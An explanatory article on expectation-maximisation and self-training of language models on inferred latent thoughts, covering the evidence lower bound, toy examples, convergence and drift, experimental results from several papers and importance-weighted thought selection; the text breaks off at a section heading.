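# Expectation-maximisation bootstrapping of language models on their own data: when repeated self-training improves a model and when it drifts

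## Language models, hidden variables and expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation bootstrapping trains a language model on text that the model itself has helped to write. Writers leave out much of the reasoning and knowledge behind a text. For example, a textbook might give the answer to an exercise without the working, or an article might make a claim without the background that supports it. A language model can write a guess at the missing part, and its developers can then train it on the original text together with the guess. If the retrained model guesses better than before, they can repeat the process. Each pass of generating data and then training on it is called a round.

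The loop follows expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. The expectation step fills in the missing part using the current model, the maximisation step refits the model to the completed data, and the two steps repeat. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) described and named the method in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, and proved that no round of it can make the observed data less probable under the model. This guarantee depends on an exact expectation step, and it concerns only the probability of the observed data, which is not always what the developers of a language model care about.

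### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities for the token that comes next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the output:

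p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To produce text, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and draws the next one, so the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning it into a probability. If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2.

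Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores (written together as θ), to raise the log-probability of the dataset's outputs, token by token. A model that fits the dataset perfectly reproduces its frequencies, so if 43% of the worked solutions start with a diagram, 43% of the model's solutions will too. The procedure does not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, so any selection has to happen beforehand, when somebody chooses the dataset.

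### Hidden variables

A hidden variable, or latent variable, influences the data but does not appear in it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by one of two routes. It takes the good route 20% of the time and gets the right answer in 90% of those cases. It takes the poor route the other 80% of the time and gets the right answer in only 30% of those cases. Somebody who sees only that the answer was right does not know which route the model took. The route is the hidden variable, z, and the right answer is the observation, x.

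The prior, p(z), is the probability of each route before the answer is seen, which is 20% for the good route and 80% for the poor one. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of the observation, here a right answer, given the route. It is 90% for the good route and 30% for the poor one. The posterior, p(z | x), is the probability of each route given that the answer is right. Out of 100 attempts, 20 take the good route and 18 of those succeed, while 80 take the poor route and 24 of those succeed. The good route's posterior probability is therefore 18/(18 + 24), or 43%.

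(Statisticians also use "likelihood" for the probability that a whole model, with its parameters θ, gives to the observed data after adding up all the values of the hidden variable. Here that is 0.42. The classical theorems about expectation-maximisation concern this second quantity, and from here on "likelihood" means that unless a route is mentioned.)

The sum has only two terms when there are two routes, but far too many when the hidden variable z is a passage of text. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) takes z to be the unstated thinking behind a piece of web text, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes it to be the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The number of possible passages multiplies with every extra token, so nobody can sum over them all to compute the likelihood or the posterior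 directly.

### The evidence lower bound

The way round this is to maximise something smaller than the log-likelihood that is easier to handle. Choose any distribution q(z) over the hidden variable, as a guess at the posterior. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

log p(x; θ) = log Σ q(z) · [p(x, z; θ) / q(z)]

The sum runs over all values of z, and p(x, z; θ) is the joint probability, prior times likelihood. The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average, with q supplying the weights. Jensen's inequality applies, because the logarithm curves downwards: the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. (The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural log is 1.61. The logs of 1 and 9 average only 1.10.) Moving the log inside the average therefore gives, as in the derivation in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026),

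log p(x; θ) ≥ Σ q(z) · log [p(x, z; θ) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. How much does the inequality give away? Since p(x, z; θ) equals p(z | x; θ) · p(x; θ), subtracting the bound from the log-likelihood leaves

log p(x; θ) − ELBO = Σ q(z) · log [q(z) / p(z | x; θ)]

This remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior. It measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is never negative and zero only when the two are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that this divergence is both the error in the guess about the hidden variable and the slack in the bound.

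In the two-route model the log-likelihood is log 0.42, or −0.868. If q is the prior, 20% and 80%, the bound is −0.984, and the gap of 0.117 is the KL divergence between the prior and the posterior. If q is the posterior, 43% and 57%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.18/0.43 for the good route and 0.24/0.57 for the poor one, and without rounding both equal 0.42. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when all the values being averaged are the same, so the bound equals the log-likelihood.

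### Why the likelihood never falls

Expectation-maximisation raises the bound by alternating between two steps. The E-step fixes the parameters and chooses the q that maximises the bound, which is the posterior under the current model. The M-step fixes that q and chooses the parameters that maximise the bound. With q fixed, this means maximising the average of log p(x, z; θ) over the filled-in values of z. This is ordinary training on completed data, with each completion weighted by its posterior probability.

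Dempster and colleagues illustrated the method on a genetics problem small enough to do by hand. A sample of 197 animals falls into four groups of 125, 18, 20 and 34. Genetic theory gives these groups probabilities of ½ + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4, and the task is to estimate π. The group of 125 is awkward because its probability is a sum, so they treated it as two groups, with probabilities ½ and π/4, whose separate sizes are unknown. Starting from π = 0.5, the E-step assigns 0.125/0.625 of the 125 animals, which is 25, to the π/4 group. The M-step then treats those 25 as an observed count and estimates π as (25 + 34) / (25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 0.608. The next two rounds give 0.624 and 0.626, and the estimates settle at 0.6268.

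The proof that such rounds never do harm needs only the bound. After an exact E-step, the bound equals the log-likelihood of the old parameters. The M-step can only raise the bound, or leave it where it was. And the log-likelihood of the new parameters is at least as high as the new bound, because that is what a lower bound means. Put together:

log p(x; θ new) ≥ ELBO(q, θ new) ≥ ELBO(q, θ old) = log p(x; θ old)

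If the M-step in the two-route model changes only the route shares and leaves each route's success rate fixed, the best shares are the posterior ones, 43% and 57%. They raise the bound from −0.868 to −0.733. The log-likelihood rises further, to −0.585, because q is the posterior of the old model, not the new one. The next E-step closes the resulting gap of 0.148 between the bound and the log-likelihood.

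The M-step does not have to be exact. The proof by Dempster and colleagues covers any M-step that improves the parameters, even if it doesn't find the best ones. This matters because fine-tuning a neural network never finds the best ones. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps increase the same function, and used this to justify updating the guess for only one hidden variable at a time. There is less room for error in the E-step, and when the hidden variable is text, q is practically never the true posterior. The bound then starts below the log-likelihood, so a round can raise the bound while the log-likelihood drops by up to the size of the starting gap.

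### Several rounds of the two-route model

We can run the example without the algebra. The model attempts the problem many times, and we keep only the solutions with right answers and refit the route shares to them. Filtering by correctness is the E-step, because the routes appear among the correct solutions in their posterior proportions. A good-route solution is three times as likely to be correct as a poor-route one (90% against 30%), so each round triples the odds of the good route.

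| Rounds completed | Odds, good to poor | Share of good route | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 42% | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% | 56% | 13.7 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 72% | 15.8 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% | 82% | 10.7 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 95% | 87% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 60.75 | 98% | 89% | 1.9 |

Accuracy nearly doubles in three rounds, although no one has taught the model anything about either route. Accuracy cannot exceed 90%, because the good route works 90% of the time and choosing it more often does not make it more reliable.

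This update is called reward-weighted regression in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The new probability of an action is its old probability times its expected reward, divided by the average reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that the update never lowers the expected reward. For a one-step task like this one, it follows from their argument that the gain is exactly the variance of the success rate across the model's attempts, divided by the current accuracy. At the start the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6², or 0.0576, and dividing by 0.42 gives the 13.7 points in the table. The second round gains more than the first because the model then divides its attempts more evenly between the routes, which raises the variance. The variance is largest when the split is even and falls to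 zero when the model uses only one route.

Their proof that the method reaches the best possible policy assumes that training can set every probability independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all the problems, so a change that helps on one may hurt on another. The example is also artificial because it treats the model's skill at each route as fixed. Fine-tuning on correct solutions would change that skill, and the 90% ceiling would change with it.

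In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derived a practical version of this loop for mathematics and programming problems. The observation is that the output earned the reward, and the hidden variable is the whole output. The E-step samples many outputs and keeps those that earned the reward, and the M-step fine-tunes the model on them. When the dataset contains many problems, this filter gives more weight to those the model already solves often. In 100 attempts at each problem, one that the model solves 42% of the time adds about 42 solutions to the training data, while one that it solves 2% of the time adds about two. Zhou and colleagues describe this implicit weighting as a bias towards easier questions.

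### One attempt or many: pass@k

The accuracy in the table is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Researchers often also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and produced at least one working program for 70.2% with 100 samples each.

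Estimating pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to measure the success rate p of single samples and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this comes out too low on average, by Jensen's inequality again. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

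Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, and k = 2, this gives 53%, while the obvious method gives 51%.

They also note that pass@k is a model's score when an all-knowing judge picks the best of its k answers, so a user without such a judge does not get that score. The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps only when there are many tries.

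If the two-route model chooses its route independently on each attempt, its pass@10 before any training is 1 − 0.58¹⁰, or 99.6%. Three rounds of training raise pass@1 from 42% to 82%, but pass@10 can hardly rise, because ten samples from the untrained model almost always include a right answer.

### Where the rounds can end

Because the likelihood never falls and cannot rise without limit, it must converge to some value, but not necessarily the highest one. Dempster and colleagues conceded that their general results "stop short" of showing convergence to the best-fitting parameters. They mention that the algorithm could end at a saddle point, from which the likelihood rises in some directions and falls in others, though a small random push would move it off that point.

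Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, asked whether the algorithm finds a local maximum of the likelihood or only a stationary point, where the likelihood has zero slope. Wu proved that it reaches a stationary point under conditions that cover many practical models, but could guarantee the best solution only when the likelihood has a single peak. Vaida (2005), in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms*, showed that the parameters also converge under fairly general conditions, though in pathological cases they cycle among a few stationary points of equal likelihood. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) studies EM with constraints on the parameters, which complicate the analysis, and remarks that practitioners usually accept a good local optimum.

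Expectation-maximisation can get stuck in a bad local optimum even with a very ordinary model such as a Gaussian mixture. This model describes data as coming from several bell-shaped clusters, and the hidden variable is the cluster to which each point belongs. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, studied a favourable case with equally large, well-separated clusters and unlimited data. Suppose there are three clusters, two of them fairly near each other and the third far away. The algorithm can put one centre midway between the two neighbours and the other two centres on the distant cluster. No small adjustment improves on this, so more rounds do not help, though a better starting point does. Jin and colleagues proved that such a solution can be worse than the best one by any margin. They also proved that, from random starting points,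 the probability of ending in a bad solution approaches one exponentially fast as the number of clusters grows.

When the posterior cannot be computed, a common substitute is to draw a finite number of samples from it, a variant known as Monte Carlo EM. Neath (2012), in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, reviews its theory and calls convergence far more complicated than for the exact algorithm. In the two-route model, for example, sampling can permanently eliminate the good route. Suppose that each round uses only ten attempts. The chance that none of the ten is a correct solution by the good route is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, the refitted model gives the good route a share of zero, so it never samples that route again and its accuracy stays at 30%.

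### Convergence, saturation and drift

Convergence means that further rounds no longer change the model's output distribution. It does not imply good performance, since the model stuck at 30% has converged, as has one that always takes the good route.

Saturation is the point at which further rounds bring no measurable gain, so it depends partly on how precise the test is. Each round of exact expectation-maximisation typically multiplies the remaining error by a roughly constant factor, so the gains become small long before they stop. In the genetics example, each round removed about 87% of the remaining error. In the two-route model, the factor approaches two thirds, and a sixth round would add 0.6 points of accuracy. On a test of 500 problems, chance alone moves a score near 90% by more than a point, so the developers would see no clear gain while the route shares were still shifting.

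Drift is change that accumulates over rounds and moves the model away from the real data or from the task. It can happen even when the mathematics is correct. Suppose the filter selects for neat layout instead of right answers, and accepts 90% of the solutions by the poor route and 30% of those by the good one, whether or not the answers are right. Each round then divides the odds of the good route by three. Over three rounds its share falls from 20% to 8%, 3% and 1%, and accuracy falls from 42% to 35%, 32% and 31%. The observation in this case is "the filter accepted the solution", and its probability rises from 78% to 85%, 88% and 89%, consistent with the theorem's guarantee that it never falls.

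## What a latent thought is and how a model is trained with it

Ruan and colleagues describe a text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process, and call a reconstructed piece of that process a latent thought. They propose that a language model should treat its training data the way a reader treats a research paper they want to learn from, checking its claims against other knowledge and filling in the skipped steps.

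One of their examples is a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". It makes sense only to a reader who knows that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a vast amount of human writing, and who recalls that a caterpillar turns the food it eats into a butterfly. Mathematical texts often leave out more than this. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite a text in which the number 890 is the answer to a problem about polynomials and divisors. One well-known competition problem with this answer is to find the largest whole number n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890. A model that sees only the problem and the answer has to predict the answer in a single step, and a small model can do little except memorise the number. If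 the text includes the working, each step is fairly easy to predict, and so is the answer.

### One network for both directions

Let X be a piece of text and Z the thought behind it. A latent thought model describes how the two arise together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

In this setup, a latent thought Z generates the text X, so inferring the thought from the text requires the posterior p(Z | X). This can't be computed exactly for passages of text, so the model learns an approximation, q(Z | X). Since Z is ordinary language, a single network can learn both p(Z, X) and q(Z | X), with the thought placed before the text in training data for the first and after it for the second.

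To prepare the data, Ruan and colleagues cut each document into chunks at sentence boundaries. The chunks vary at random between one and 20 sentences, with an average of about eight. Each chunk receives one thought. A coin flip then decides where the thought goes:

- If it goes before the chunk, the model learns to produce a thought from the preceding text and then to predict the chunk with the thought's help. This trains p(Z, X).
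- If it goes after the chunk, the model learns to infer a thought from text that it has already read. This trains q(Z | X).

Special tokens mark where each thought begins and ends. Another token at the start indicates whether the thought should explain the chunk the model has just read or prepare for the next one. Training is otherwise standard next-token prediction.

This connects directly to expectation-maximisation. With C for the preceding text, the log-probabilities of the tokens in a thought-first example add up to

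log p(Z | C) + log p(X | Z, C) = log p(Z, X | C)

The M-step maximises the average of this quantity. When another model writes the thoughts, that model performs the E-step, and training on its thoughts amounts to one M-step. The thoughts already exist in that case, so the thought-last examples are not strictly necessary until the model has to write its own thoughts for the next round.

At test time, the prompt ends with the token that opens a thought. The model writes its working there, as it learned to do in training, then closes the thought and gives the answer. One test problem asks for the greater of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. In its thought, the model sets up 2n + 1 = 35, finds n = 17 and compares 289 with 324. After the thought, it writes only the answer, 324.

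### Paraphrases, chains of thought and hidden vectors

Unlike a paraphrase, which restates a document, a latent thought adds what the document leaves out, and the original text is kept alongside it. Ruan and colleagues give the example of a web page about principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with fewer variables. The page says that the data must first be centred on zero, without properly explaining why. The added thought explains that without centring, the variances along the axes would reflect the mean of the data as well as its spread. A plain paraphrase would only have repeated the instruction. The distinction is less clear when the paraphraser is also told to add reasoning, so the experiment below includes that variant.

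Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. It needs no extra training, and the model does not know the answer while it writes the steps. The writer of a latent thought for training data, however, can see the text that the thought should lead to. This makes the task much easier, because explaining a result takes less skill than finding it, but the writer can also produce thoughts that nobody could have had without knowing the result.

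The phrase "latent reasoning" often refers to a different line of methods, described in *Thinking in Latents* (2026), that feed a network's internal state vectors back into it so that it can compute for several steps without producing any words. People cannot read these vectors, and an existing chatbot cannot supply them as training data, though it can easily write a thought in English. It is also unclear how much the vectors contribute in some of these methods. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing the vectors from two such methods, Coconut and CODI, changed accuracy very little, especially on logical reasoning tasks.

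### Whether the thought has to be the author's

Very few writers record their thinking, so nobody can check inferred thoughts against the real ones at scale. The mathematics doesn't require them to match either, because the joint probability depends only on how plausible the thought is given the preceding text and how easy it makes the chunk to predict.

The formula does rule out one way of cheating. A thought that simply repeats the chunk in advance would make the chunk certain, so p(X | Z) would be 1. But the thought would then be as hard to predict as the chunk itself, and nothing would be gained. A good thought reaches the text through steps that are each reasonably likely. (When an outside model writes one thought per chunk and the researchers keep them all, nothing enforces this. Selecting among several thoughts comes in the next section.)

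Researchers differ in how closely they try to imitate the author's thinking. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, try to recreate the experience of writing, including "Hmm" and "Aha!", recalled facts, decisions and double-checking. For example, given a court's short explanation for redacting some bidding information, their model generates the thoughts of a writer who finds the general appeal to confidentiality too weak and settles on the harm to the bidders' competitive position. In their view, the thoughts generated in Ruan and colleagues' work mainly add background knowledge instead. Wang and colleagues ask for an expert reader's analysis, which makes no claim about the author.

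*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the writing process for whole scientific papers. Models generate a writing request, a plan and some deliberation before each section, and the sections stay unchanged. The model that writes the deliberation for an early section is given summaries of the later ones, so it plans the paper with the findings already available, which rarely happens in real research.

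Xu and colleagues also compared the thoughts that three sizes of the same model family wrote for the same 10,000 papers. The smallest model favoured words such as "imagine" and "humble", the middle one "okay" and "wait", and the largest "furthermore" and "ultimately". Because the papers were the same, these habits must come from the models. Training on the reconstructed thoughts still improved the students' writing compared with training on the plain papers, and preserved their general reasoning. This suggests that a thought can be useful for training even if it doesn't faithfully record what the paper's author was thinking.

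A latent thought can be wrong about the subject or about the author's thinking, and these are separate errors. A faulty derivation that happens to reach the right formula may still make the formula easier to predict, and the model will learn the faulty derivation too.

### The experiment with GPT-4o-mini

Ruan and colleagues first tested the format with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The student was TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with no special training in mathematics. They continued its training on web pages rich in mathematical reasoning, limiting the raw text to 480 million unique tokens and training on 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats. They gave GPT-4o-mini each chunk with the three before it, and it generated about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts, more than twice the length of the original text.

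The comparison included four other models trained with the same budget. One trained on the raw text about 16 times over, with a safeguard against overfitting. Another trained on 8 billion tokens of raw text without repetition, almost 17 times as much distinct text, and the researchers expected it to be an upper bound. The last two trained on paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, one using four ordinary styles and the other using paraphrases with detailed reasoning steps inserted.

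The tests were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last two rows of the table are ablations, in which the researchers removed one feature of the method to see what it contributed.

| Training data or variant | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
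| Raw text, all fresh | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Thoughts mixed into the raw text, unpaired | 22.4% | 20.2% | 33.3% |
| Latent thoughts, reasoning in plain text at test time | 20.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% |

Training with latent thoughts beat even training on the fresh text, although the model went through its 480 million raw tokens only about five times. But GPT-4o-mini contains far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, and its thoughts added some of that knowledge to the training data. The paraphrases with reasoning are a fairer comparison because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. Latent thoughts scored 6 points higher than these paraphrases on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K, but little more than one point higher on the multiple-choice test.

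GPT-4o-mini also wrote the worked examples in the test prompts, following the same instructions as for the thoughts, which might have given the latent thought model an advantage. But when worked examples from earlier studies were used instead, the model's lead grew because the baselines did worse.

For the first ablation, Ruan and colleagues treated the thoughts as ordinary text and mixed them in equal amounts with randomly chosen chunks, so that thoughts were no longer paired with the chunks they explained. Scores dropped, and they conclude that the gains come mainly from the design of the latent thought model and only partly from the quality of the thoughts. This is plausible for GSM8K, where the unpaired thoughts do slightly worse than the paraphrases with reasoning. It fits the MATH results less well, because latent thoughts score almost 20 points higher than repeated raw text there,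 and unpaired thoughts still score nearly 17 points higher. Most of the improvement on MATH apparently comes from training on a large amount of mathematics written by GPT-4o-mini, whether or not it is paired with the text it explains.

The second ablation used the same trained model and changed only the test. The worked examples now had their reasoning in plain text, and the software blocked the tokens that open a thought. The MATH score fell by 5 points and the GSM8K score by more than 10. This drop is unsurprising because the model had learned to reason after those tokens. When such a model is used, the test format therefore has to match the training format.

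### Larger models and other kinds of text

Wang and colleagues extended the idea from continued training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model to training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They also simplified it by dropping the chunks, coin flips and role tokens and putting the thought after the whole document, which is the posterior order in Ruan and colleagues' scheme. The model predicts every word of a document before the thought appears, so the thought doesn't make the number 890 any easier to predict. The benefit has to come from learning to write the explanation afterwards.

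The gain was still large. Compared with a model trained on the same number of tokens but only raw text, GSM8K rose from 19.2% to 50.1% and MATH from 9.1% to 21.8%. The average over five tests rose from 26.2% to 43.9%, close to the 46.8% of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens. That ratio overstates the saving in data because it counts only the student's data, while the thoughts came from Qwen3-8B, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. The raw-text model's 26.2% on MMLU is also near chance, and the test gave no credit when the software could not find an answer in the output, so part of the gap may reflect a better grasp of the answer format.

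In a second run, Wang and colleagues tested the shortage of text more directly by limiting the raw text to 10 billion tokens and training for 40 billion. The raw-text model made four passes over the text, and its scores levelled off or rose slowly. The model with thoughts used the whole budget on a single pass and was still improving steadily at the end.

Mathematics suits the method particularly well, so results on general web text are a useful check. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of such text, plus material written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured how well each model predicted unseen web pages, then estimated how many times as much real text an ordinary model would need to do equally well. With 32 additions per document, the estimate was 1.48 for separate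 paraphrases and 1.80 for latent thoughts. Joining a page and all its paraphrases into one long document gave 1.64, so about half of the advantage of latent thoughts over separate paraphrases does not require thoughts.

The effect of including reasoning in the training data also depends on the type of question in the test. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic questions and answers, with and without reasoning between them. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%, but barely changed the multiple-choice score (42.2% against 41.8%). The effect may be small because language models also wrote the rest of the data, which probably left less unsaid than web text does.

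### Thinking during mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between a model's first, general training and its final training on instructions and tasks. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models at Meta to generate thoughts in the middle of ordinary text. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, inserted thoughts wherever they seemed to fit, and the smaller student model learned to reproduce both the text and the thoughts. Then, in a stage of reinforcement learning, the student received the beginning of a passage and wrote a thought followed by a continuation. gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the real one closely enough, and the reward was 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Thoughts were therefore rewarded only for helping to predict the text, whether or not they matched what its author had in mind.

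Llama-3-8B averaged 4.8% on five reasoning tests at the start and 10.0% after mid-training on raw text. Imitating the inserted thoughts raised the average to 22.2%, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 33.9%. All versions then improved with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The version with the complete thinking stage reached 38.4%, compared with 12.0% for the model that skipped mid-training and 16.5% for the one mid-trained on raw text.

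The project's web page, Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training*, presents the first of these comparisons as a 3.2-fold improvement. The low starting score makes the improvement look larger than it is. Llama-3-8B scored only 1.2% on GSM8K in these tests, while Wang and colleagues measured 47% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with worked examples in the prompt. The model could evidently do much more before this training than its score suggests, and some of the improvement must come from learning to set out a solution. The comparison with raw-text mid-training is better, though that model also scored low on GSM8K, at 15.6%.

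Results for a stronger model were mixed. Qwen3-8B began at 90.7% on GSM8K and fell to 63.9% after training to imitate the thoughts, compared with 82.2% after training on raw text. Reinforcement learning then brought it back to 89.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score rose from 38.8% to 42.5% over the whole process. Wang and colleagues also saw larger gains for Llama models than for Qwen models, and suspect that the Llama models' earlier training included less reasoning. Inserted thoughts seem to help most when the earlier data contained few of them.

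### How strong the outside model has to be

Some evidence suggests that a student can get beyond the model that writes its thoughts. Ruan and colleagues worry that it can't, which would make the method useless for the most capable models. But when Kim and colleagues made the student five times larger and kept the same thought writer, the benefit grew. It should have shrunk if the student were only copying a superior model. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly led to better students than thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter one. On a set of competition problems, for example, the students scored 17.7% with the smaller model's thoughts and 11.7% with the larger model's, though the smaller model's thoughts led to slightly lower scores on GPQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's thoughts may be easier to learn from.

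Ishibashi and colleagues came closest to doing without a stronger model. They trained Google's Gemma2-9B on thoughts from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, using 150,000 short passages from science and mathematics and another 150,000 from law. Accuracy on the full MMLU test rose from 65.8% before training to 67.3% with the plain science passages and 69.1% with thoughts added. For law, it rose to 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. On the hardest questions, adding thoughts raised accuracy by about 8 points. These gains are modest and come from a single set of thoughts, and the researchers did not have the retrained model write a better set.

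## Inferring better thoughts than the model usually samples

Ishibashi and colleagues stopped after one set of thoughts. The retrained model could write a new set for the same text, train on it, and repeat, but Ruan and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it is unclear why a model should improve by training on its own samples. Suppose the model writes a clear derivation for 10% of passages and a vague remark for the other 90%. The new dataset then contains the same mixture, so the existing model already fits it best. Chance also shifts the frequencies a little each time, and nothing corrects these shifts.

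This objection applies mainly to the approximate posterior q(Z | X), which writes a thought after reading the text and so would be training on its own output. The same network also serves as the joint model p(Z, X), which has to produce the thought before the text, so it can still learn something from thoughts written with hindsight. But this training only raises the probability that the joint model assigns to those thoughts, without improving them.

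### Sampling several thoughts and keeping one

Ruan and colleagues call their loop Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts, or BoLT. Its E-step adds a selection among several samples. For each chunk of text X, with the preceding text C as context, it works as follows:

1. The current model samples K thoughts from q(Z | X, C). The default is K = 4, at temperature 1.
2. The software gives each thought the weight w = p(Z, X | C) / q(Z | X, C).
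3. It draws one of the K thoughts at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and discards the rest.

The same network computes both probabilities, p with the thought placed before the chunk and q with the thought placed after it. At any other temperature, the samples would not follow the distribution in the denominator.

Leaving out C, which is the same for all K thoughts, the weight has three factors:

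w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The first factor favours thoughts that are plausible in advance, and the second favours thoughts that make the text easy to predict.

The denominator lowers the weight of thoughts that the model proposes often. This corrects for double counting, although Ruan and colleagues describe these thoughts as "too obvious". A thought's expected number of appearances among the K samples is already proportional to q, and multiplying q by w gives p(Z, X), which is proportional to the posterior.

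In this invented example, K = 4 and a chunk states the answer to a small problem. Real passages have far smaller probabilities, so the software uses their logarithms.

| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague remark | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Standard derivation | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Answer copied in advance | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5% |
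| Less common derivation | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 45% |

Selection gives the two derivations a combined chance of 85%, compared with 50% if each of the four had a 25% chance. The less common derivation has a lower joint probability than the standard one (0.0036 against 0.0080), but the model samples it less than half as often, so its weight is slightly higher.

The E-step is supposed to sample from the posterior, which usually spreads its probability over many reasonable thoughts. Always keeping the thought with the highest weight would favour whichever kind of thought the current sampler proposes too rarely, and would overcorrect by making that kind more common than it is under the posterior.

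### The importance-weighted bound

Statisticians call this kind of correction importance weighting. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, used it to build a tighter version of the evidence lower bound. Their starting point is that the weights, averaged over all the thoughts that q might propose, give the probability of the text:

Σ q(Z | X) · [p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)] = Σ p(Z, X) = p(X)

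The mean of K sampled weights is therefore an unbiased estimate of p(X), even if q is a poor guess at the posterior, as long as q can propose every thought that p allows. Jensen's inequality then says that the logarithm of this mean is too low on average:

average of log [(w₁ + … + w_K) / K] ≤ log p(X)

The left-hand side is the importance-weighted bound, which is the ordinary ELBO when K = 1. In the example, the logarithm of the mean weight, 0.05, is −3.00, while the mean of the four log-weights is −3.36. A single poor sample, such as the copied answer with log-weight −4.61, can greatly lower the ordinary bound. Burda and colleagues consider this penalty too strict, since a sampler that puts only a fifth of its samples in the right region may still be good enough when it can draw several.

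The bound gets tighter, or at least no looser, with every additional sample. Leaving out each of four weights in turn gives four means of three weights each, and the average of these means is the mean of all four weights. By Jensen's inequality, the log of the overall mean is at least as high as the average log of the three-weight means. The four-sample bound is therefore at least as high as the three-sample bound, and the same argument works for any K. In the example, the bound averages −3.36 over all single weights, −3.11 over all pairs and −3.02 over all triples, and it is −3.00 with all four weights. Burda and colleagues also proved that the bound approaches log p(X) as K grows, provided the weights have an upper limit.

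### What selection does to the thoughts

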